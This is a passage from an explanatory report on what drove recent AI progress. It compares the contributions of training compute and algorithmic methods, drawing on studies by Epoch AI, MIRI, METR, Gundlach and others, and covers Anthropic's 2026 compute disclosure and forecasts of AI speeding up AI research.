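The trained model was far more reliable but could solve slightly fewer problems in total. On new problems of the same kind, its success rate in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The pattern held for models with up to 32 billion parameters and for programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 before RL and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23.

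Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, so Yue's team read its reasoning on problems it rarely solved. For most of these problems, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The team also found that the original model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, which suggests that it could easily have written them itself, though the team checked this on only two problems.

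They think this happens because a language model can write too many different sequences for random exploration to work. The model searches near what it learned in pretraining, and RL rewards the best of what it finds. Distillation can go further because the teacher supplies reasoning that the student would not have found. The Go programs that Sutton admired improved without any such limit, but they had far fewer possible moves to explore.

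The training may have been too short. Yue's team stopped this experiment after 450 steps and left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the original. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project in which another team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. That team reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond the original's abilities.

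*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is, as its title indicates, a direct reply to Yue's team. The 2026 paper is about training with a curriculum, in which the developer controls which problems the model sees and when. This could plausibly get around the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. A model that almost never solves hard problems can practise on easier ones until it sometimes solves the hard ones, and RL can then reward those successes.

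Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. As with answers of many tokens, a modest gain on each step greatly raises the chance of getting every step right. RL may teach the model no new step, but someone who needs the whole task done would reasonably say that only the trained model can do it. Most of Yue's problems had solutions of at most a few thousand words, and a pretrained model seems very unlikely to produce something like the Navier–Stokes proof in any practical number of attempts.

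Yue's experiments are therefore good evidence that short RL runs on small models mostly draw out abilities the models already have. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, which have had far more RL on much longer tasks.

### A jump and a steeper trend

Epoch AI looked for the effect of reasoning models in four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well they predicted the later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described three of the measures taken together. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

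The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not apply to other work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

Epoch AI's separate analysis of its capabilities index dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because a trend line that bends without a break has to bend before a sudden jump to pass through the higher scores that follow. If scores rose by 7 points a year, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then rose by 14 points a year, the two straight lines would meet about five months before the jump.

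A jump followed by a steeper trend could mean that developers found a new method and then rapidly increased the compute behind it, or that they found one and kept improving it. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If Ord is right, the part of the trend that comes from more RL compute should fade as RL takes up a larger share of training costs.

### Which came first?

Nobody got reliable reasoning by enlarging pretraining alone, so a new method was necessary in practice. GPT-4.5 had a larger pretraining run but still trailed o1 and o3, and extra attempts helped GPT-4o very little. Pretraining may still have supplied the raw ability.

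The demonstration was cheap only if the cost of its base model is excluded. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, which would have cost over $5 million at the same price. Pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times GPT-3's total, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and counting only the 37 billion parameters the base model uses for each token. A researcher with $202,000 and no access to such a model could not have built R1-Zero.

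It is also unclear which system counts as the demonstration. If a single success is enough, Yue's results suggest that the pretrained models had already demonstrated much of the reasoning, and RL made it dependable. If the system must be dependable, o1 was the demonstration, and OpenAI's charts show that it was already benefiting from large increases in compute when the public first saw it. Either way, developers had to scale up pretraining before they could demonstrate the new method, which they then scaled up too. This sequence is closest to the view that computing power and good methods depend on each other.

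The two years between STaR and o1 are harder to explain. Developers may have been waiting for stronger pretrained models, or they may have had good enough models but not yet the right way to train them. One test would be to apply R1-Zero's training to a model from 2020, such as GPT-3. If it learned to reason well, that would suggest developers had lacked the method. If it failed as DeepSeek's smallest models did, even with plenty of RL compute, the method would have been of little use until pretraining improved.

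## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

R1-Zero needed both a new training method and an expensive pretrained model, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of its capability came from the method. The question is easier to answer for many models over several years, where researchers can estimate how fast training compute grew, how fast methods improved, and how much each added to the average yearly gain.

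Researchers first measure how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same score. They then work out how much of the improvement in each year's best models the growth in training compute can explain, and count the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists similarly credit technology with whatever economic growth they can't explain by extra workers and machines.

### From growth rates to shares

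If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide the total:

methods' share = ln g / (ln g + ln c)

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency and c is the yearly growth in compute. With g = 6 and c = 4.5, the share is 1.79 / (1.79 + 1.50), or 54%. The table keeps compute growth at 4.5-fold and varies the efficiency gain over the range researchers have proposed.

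| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Methods' share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 13.5-fold | 42% | 58% |
| Sixfold | 27-fold | 54% | 46% |
| Sixteenfold | 72-fold | 65% | 35% |
| Sixtyfold | 270-fold | 73% | 27% |

The shares vary much less than the rates. Whether a researcher chooses sixfold or sixtyfold for efficiency, methods supplied more than half of the gain and compute at least a quarter. The growth rate of compute affects the shares even less. If it was 3.6-fold, the figure from Epoch AI's data used in the review of Cotra's forecast, methods' share rises by only three or four percentage points in each row.

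If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a 54% share for better methods means that a developer who stopped enlarging its training runs but kept finding better methods at the old rate would progress at 54% of its former speed. Progress might be slower still if finding better methods takes large computers.

### Threefold, then sixfold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a short history of these estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The standard reference is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They used data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell by about two-thirds each year, halving roughly every seven and a half months. At that rate, compute contributed somewhat more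 to progress than methods did. But their data ended before developers began to release reasoning models, and the paper focuses on pretraining, so it is a better guide to that period than to 2026.

Ho returned to the question in the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compute and methods both improved almost every year, so a comparison of old models with new ones can't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore relied on the slope they had estimated within each generation of Llama models, where the recipe stayed the same. The team used the formula

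C = k ln F + b

- C is the model's capability on the paper's scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.
- F is the number of operations used to train it.
- k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys.
- b is the capability that compute does not explain, which the team treats as the quality of the methods.

The average k across the Llama models was 0.168. With that number fixed, the team could calculate b for any model with a known score and known training compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, which is the source of the sixfold estimate.

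By the same figures, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods supplied 0.297, or 54%. The other 0.253 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year (e^(0.253/0.168)), the growth rate in the table above.

The split between compute and methods depends on k, which differs across the three generations of Llama. The last column below is each yearly gain from methods divided by the total of 0.55.

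| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | Fivefold (2 to 10) | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Fourfold (1 to 10) | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Twentyfold (7 to 50) | 73% |

When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so methods account for more of the progress in the formula. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Allowing for all the uncertainty, they say that methods alone might add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year. That would be between under a fifth and about nine-tenths of the total, with the 54% estimate in the middle.

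The sixfold figure also depends on the choice of models. It follows the most capable ones, some of which got there by using a great deal of compute. When the team instead followed the models with the highest b, efficiency grew about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. The formula also assumes that a better method helps equally at every size, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help large training runs much more.

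The two papers don't show that progress in methods doubled between 2023 and 2025. Ho's later paper uses benchmark scores of finished models, so it includes the gains from RL and from longer thinking, which a study of pretraining leaves out. The paper describes reasoning models as a notable algorithmic improvement and says they probably explain why capabilities rose faster than expected after September 2024. The uncertainty interval around the sixfold estimate also easily includes threefold.

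### Catching up is faster than leading

Matching an existing model is easier than building the original. The second developer knows that the goal is possible, can copy whatever the first developer published, and can train on the first model's outputs. The cost of matching an existing capability therefore falls faster than the cost of reaching a new one.

MIRI's analysis measures this catch-up rate for models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. The slope shows how fast the required compute fell. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold fall per year, which the title rounds to 60, and the median gives a 16-fold fall. The required compute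 halves about every two months by the average and about every three by the median.

The compute needed fell only twofold a year at one level but 30,000-fold a year at another. Taking other studies into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Ho, objected that two wasteful models drove the result. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B and xAI trained Grok 3 with huge amounts of compute, which many people think made up for inefficient methods. Models like these inflate the catch-up rate. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a new score when a more careful one would have needed 4 × 10²⁵. A year later, another developer reaches the same score with 4 × 10²⁴. The measured improvement is a hundredfold, but the improvement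 over good practice at the start is only tenfold.

The objection proved weaker than it looked when MIRI's author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong. He still thought the method unreliable because its answers ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. He also thought it overstated progress, since developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and newer models often think for longer, which uses compute that the analysis doesn't count. But he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

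Although the two disagreed about how to describe past progress, they made similar forecasts about a concrete case. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Shah predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with around 3 × 10²³ operations, a 13-fold saving, and gave an 80% chance that the saving would be between about fourfold and 63-fold. MIRI's author also thought a 13-fold saving quite likely.

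The 16-fold and 60-fold figures are therefore good evidence that a capability soon takes fewer resources to reproduce once it exists. They are a poor guide to how the leading developers got ahead, because those developers had nobody to copy. The lower rows of the first table are best read as upper limits on how much better methods contributed at the frontier.

### Anthropic's training runs

The leading companies keep their training compute secret, which weakens all of these studies. Outsiders estimate the compute from leaks, chip purchases and prices, or leave a model out when they can't. In December 2026 Anthropic provided a rare check on those estimates.

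In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as McCandlish also disclosed, and IT之家 reports that many used far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply on the same page that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

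The disclosure is remarkable when compared with GPT-4, which took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the largest training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year for the next three years, they would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations used at most 3.3 times GPT-4's compute and less than a twenty-fifth of the projected amount.

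Ho's formula gives a rough estimate of compute's contribution. With k at 0.168, 3.3 times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 3.3, or about 0.20 units of capability. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, and a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been better than GPT-5, so extra training compute would explain less than a fifth of that model's advantage over GPT-4. This upper limit ranges from 14% to 23% across the k values from the three Llama generations. The calculation compares two companies' models and relies on a leak for GPT-4, but only a large error would raise compute's share to half.

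GPT-5 was an earlier, similar case: it took less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculates that GPT-5's pretraining would have taken 10²⁷ operations if it had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models.

If outsiders overestimated Claude's compute, they may also have overestimated how much compute contributed to progress, depending on how their error changed over time. An estimate that is always three times too high still gives the right growth rate, but an overestimate that widens exaggerates growth. Suppose outsiders believed that a company's training runs had grown 20-fold in two years when they had really grown fivefold. Actual growth would be about 2.25-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Under Ho's formula, compute would then account for only 0.14 of the 0.55 units gained each year, methods' share would rise from 54% to 75%, and the yearly gain in efficiency would be nearly twelvefold.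 Kaplan does not say whether outsiders' error was constant or widened.

He also gives no percentage for "dominated". He was arguing that a limit on pretraining loss would miss most of what makes models more capable, and a large role for other methods supports that argument. But IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports McCandlish's view that the disclosure also puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and that the lower legal threshold Anthropic now favours may affect it more than most developers. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, the split between compute and methods at Anthropic may not be typical.

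Neither of them plays down compute in general. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR's examination of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, addressed the narrower question of whether the company's progress had sped up, and if so why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

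According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

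METR confidently concludes that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in capability, but this does not rule out a contribution from compute to overall progress. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at the old rate, it kept adding to capability at the old rate, and the extra progress came from something else.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, infers that methods must have sped up by more than overall progress did, since compute is one of two inputs. She estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

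Ho's central figures lead to a similar result. If effective compute had been growing 27-fold a year (4.5-fold from compute times sixfold from methods), progress at 1.9 times that pace would mean growth of about 520-fold a year (27^1.9). If compute still supplied 4.5-fold, methods would have to supply about 116-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods would be improving 2.7 times as fast as before, and their share of progress would rise from 54% to 76%.

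A 116-fold yearly gain in efficiency is more than twice the top of Ho's range for earlier years. The calculation applies a public index's figures to an internal one, so the exact number means little. But it is high enough to raise doubt that better training methods account for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. Longer thinking or closer tuning to benchmarks could also raise AECI scores, which would inflate the estimated efficiency gain.

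### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

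Cotra checks whether this is plausible by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work. She assumes that their labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling either multiplies the supply of new methods by the square root of two. For methods to arrive two to three times as fast without extra growth in experiment compute, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold.

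That is close to the estimate from Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model. They reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR found hard to interpret. Cotra's answer could also easily be half or twice as large with slightly different assumptions.

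The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a post on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024). Progress at the frontier became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost all of the speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

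This would help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Those developers' earlier scores already contain OpenAI's speed-up, so the remaining change is smaller. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered at the beginning. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, but outsiders can't see what that judgement is based on. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for the split between compute and methods, because RL and help from AI both count as methods, unless Anthropic also greatly increased the compute it used for RL. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

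The evidence that would settle the question is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks as missing. According to Cotra, so are METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publicly that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

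METR could at least say when its conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR can treat its statement about training compute as fairly firm, because it saw the records and expressed confidence. The 80% figure is a guess, though the people who made it saw more than anyone else outside the company.

### What else counts as a better method

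All these estimates count as algorithmic progress any improvement that training compute doesn't explain. Some of this improvement comes from inventions, such as a new network design or a better rule for RL. The rest comes from other sources, several of which used compute that the estimates leave out.

Better data is probably the largest source of progress from better methods. Patel and Han concluded that it accounts for most of the recent progress in pretraining. A developer that filters its text more carefully, or pays experts to write difficult problems, can reach the same score with a smaller training run. This is an improvement in method, but a competitor with the same network design could not reproduce the gain without access to the data.

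The training compute of a distilled model doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a large model, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10²³ operations. If the two score about the same, the required compute seems to have fallen 30-fold, yet nobody could have built the small model that way without the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. MIRI's analysis includes them, which suits its purpose, because a developer trying to catch up really can save that much compute. Synthetic data causes the same problem when generating it takes a lot of compute.

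The same caution applies to Anthropic's disclosure. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may have learned from text that a larger model wrote or graded. If so, Kaplan's figure would not include the compute used to train the larger model, and the estimate that compute explains less than a fifth of the improvement since GPT-4 could be too low.

These studies also leave out the compute a model uses when it thinks for longer. An index based on final scores counts the whole improvement from a reasoning model such as R1 as progress in training methods, although part of it comes from the extra inference compute used each time the model runs.

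Some of the remainder may not be progress. A developer can raise scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, and test questions can end up in the training text. Either makes newer models look more efficient than they are. The effect is hard to measure, but it should be largest on popular benchmarks and smallest on new or private ones. Only Anthropic could train towards the internal tests in AECI. METR, however, suggested that the gap between its estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 might exist because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

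Finding better methods also costs money, and it can cost far more than the final training runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. An estimate that counts only the compute used in final runs credits the gains from a successful experiment to better methods and omits the compute used for the experiment.

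## Whether new methods can be discovered without large computers

If companies use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, inventing new methods may depend on large computers, which is the central claim of the interdependent view. A developer may need a large computer to find a method, to check that it works at full size, or to get its full benefit. If so, forecasters can't treat compute and methods as separate trends, because slower growth in one would slow the other. Sceptics also can't count on seeing each new ability demonstrated in a laboratory with little compute first.

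### Which inventions mattered

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular inventions. The 2024 paper behind the threefold yearly estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

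Most components individually made training less than twice as efficient. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team then added other researchers' estimates for changes it had not tested, such as better data, and the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

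The missing gains appeared when the team compared models of different sizes. It trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to the avoidable loss of each design. Ten times the compute cut the avoidable loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale:

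| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| A loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| A loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Typical large training run of 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical large training run of 2023 | 352 times |

The first two rows fall within the range of the experiments, and the last two come from extending the curves. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper, but the transformer seems to be an exception. Smaller changes to transformers after 2017 barely affected the slope.

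Hoffmann's advice to train smaller models on more text also helped large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Hoffmann's balance of model size and text multiplied that by 3.7, and all the other changes they counted multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

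The exact multipliers are uncertain because they are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 60,000 times as many. If the difference between the two slopes differed by 25%, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, instead of 3,360, even with the curves still matching the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two large changes account for most of the gain in each case. But few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

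These results also make it harder to divide credit between compute and methods. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines a developer that switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew tenfold as training runs grew, the usual calculation would record a tenfold improvement in methods over those years. The extra gain required both the transformer and the larger training runs, so it can't be credited to either alone.

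The same post describes large gains at a modest, fixed level of ability. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after about $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The post tentatively attributes a factor of six in that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, five to better learning methods, 2.5 to software tuned for the hardware, and eight to better data. If that is roughly right, better methods, including software and data, cut the cost about a hundredfold without an increase in scale. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data and left it out of the 3,360-fold total, so the team's case for interdependence is strongest for network design and may not apply to better data.

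### What a small trial can hide

Hoffmann's proportions show how a valuable method can look worthless in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula for loss as correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's earlier advice. Their equation gives these results:

| Size of the run under Kaplan's advice | Compute needed under Hoffmann's advice | Efficiency gain |
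|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ operations | 68% | 1.5-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 99% | 1.01-fold |
| 10²¹ | 54% | 1.8-fold |
| 10²² | 29% | 3.4-fold |
| 10²³ | 14% | 7.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 6% | 18-fold |

The new proportions save 94% of the compute at 10²⁴ operations but only about 1% at 10¹⁹, which a laboratory testing at that scale could easily mistake for chance. If it also tested them at 10¹⁷, it would see the advantage shrink as the runs grew and might reasonably expect the method to become harmful in larger ones.

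Real developers probably gained less than the table suggests. Kaplan's advice implied about 700 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind used on Gopher, but Gopher had only 280 billion. DeepMind had avoided much of the mistake, so better proportions would have made Gopher's training two to three times as efficient, rather than about 13 times. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, only the developer knows which proportions were used.

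Even so, the calculation helps explain why the correction took until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required an expensive series of large runs. The correction would probably have failed a requirement that researchers show a method works in a small laboratory before anyone pays to scale it up.

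The transformer beat earlier systems while training on eight chips, and Gundlach's team needed only eight older chips and three days for the final experiments showing that its scaling curve was steeper. A small laboratory can therefore discover some methods whose benefits depend on scale if it tests several sizes and compares the trends. This works when the trends stay straight, as they seem to for the transformer, but it would have failed for Hoffmann's proportions of model size to training data.

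Gundlach's team also knew in advance which design had won. A laboratory with a hundred promising ideas must choose which to test at a larger scale without that knowledge, and it will sometimes discard a good idea because its early results are poor. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a laboratory that kept only the winners of small trials would miss them.

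### Ideas that needed little compute

Most new methods have not needed an enormous computer at first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

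Developers could have produced about half of these innovations with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that legal limits on compute alone would probably not dramatically slow progress in methods.

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to test, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among processors, used hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s. A limit on hardware might therefore have prevented its discovery, even though a limit on total operations would not have.

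Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, while Gundlach's team measures how much each change helped. The transformer appears in both studies and shows that their findings can be consistent. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so discovering the transformer took little computing power, but developers needed far larger computers to get most of the benefit. That supports the demonstration-first view of how inventions begin and the interdependent view of how they become valuable.

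Barnett probably underestimates how much computing power the inventions required. Publications rarely mention failed experiments, and other researchers often run the large-scale tests after the first paper on a method is published. The list also omits secret methods and everything developed for reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use fewer, so they might have made the same discoveries with less computing power.

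The compute used for innovations that did need experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations, and the typical hardware used will be equivalent to around 1,000 H100s. That much compute is far beyond the reach of most universities, but it is ten to a hundred times less than the largest developers used in training a model in 2025. This fits Sutskever's view of how much compute it takes to prove an idea.

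### Progress on a fixed computer

If a developer could buy no more chips, better methods might keep improving its models or eventually stop helping. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models of this situation:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

- C is the capability of the AI system.
- A is the quality of the methods.
- T is the compute used for training.
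- min(A, T) is whichever of A and T is smaller.

In the first model, a tenfold improvement in methods always helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute. In the second, better methods help only until A reaches T, after which the developer needs more compute to benefit from further improvements. The table starts with A and T both equal to 1.

| Methods improve | Compute grows | Capability, first model | Capability, second model |
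|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Not at all | 10 | 1 |
| Not at all | 10-fold | 10 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 100 | 100 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 |

The two models give the same result as long as methods and compute grow together, as they have for years. They differ only once compute falls behind, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's results as conclusive evidence against the first model, but they offer the second as an extreme case.

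They also give a good reason to doubt that progress would stall. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected larger computers every year. Nobody could have tested a method that needed a far larger computer than existed, and developers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed one. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for those methods instead, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist or how much they would help.

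The answer strongly affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own methods faster and faster without new chips. Davidson explains that many of these forecasts depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research resources. In the simplest version, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below.

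Methods that help more at larger scale can make r look too high. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a network design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient when developers discover it and four times as efficient after they have enlarged their runs a thousandfold. Someone who used the fourfold figure to forecast progress on fixed hardware would count a gain that depended on extra chips.

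Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare models at most a year apart. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold.

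On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. That is modest compared with the mixture-of-experts example, but it could decide the outcome if r is near 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research resources both tripled each year, which puts the same ratio at almost exactly 1. The correction would lower it to about 0.76. Their fuller model also depends on how much a better AI system adds to research, and both sets of figures are too rough for a firm conclusion. Davidson asks companies to publish results from running new methods at the old scale, which would replace the invented numbers with measurements.

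### How companies use their compute

Companies' budgets show how much they think experiments matter. In 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company trying to spend efficiently will put more money into the inputs it expects to contribute more. OpenAI evidently thought experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models were together worth far more compute than the final runs.

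The exact split between training and research spending is uncertain. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion of research spending in 2024, and combined it with training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

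The size of the final training run can understate how much compute a model took to develop. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 probably took more to develop when experiments are included. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

If catching up is easier than leading, developers that follow others should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. Denain and Wu find some support for this at MiniMax, which spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. One video model accounts for much of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI, and without it MiniMax's share could be as low as 12%. Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern.

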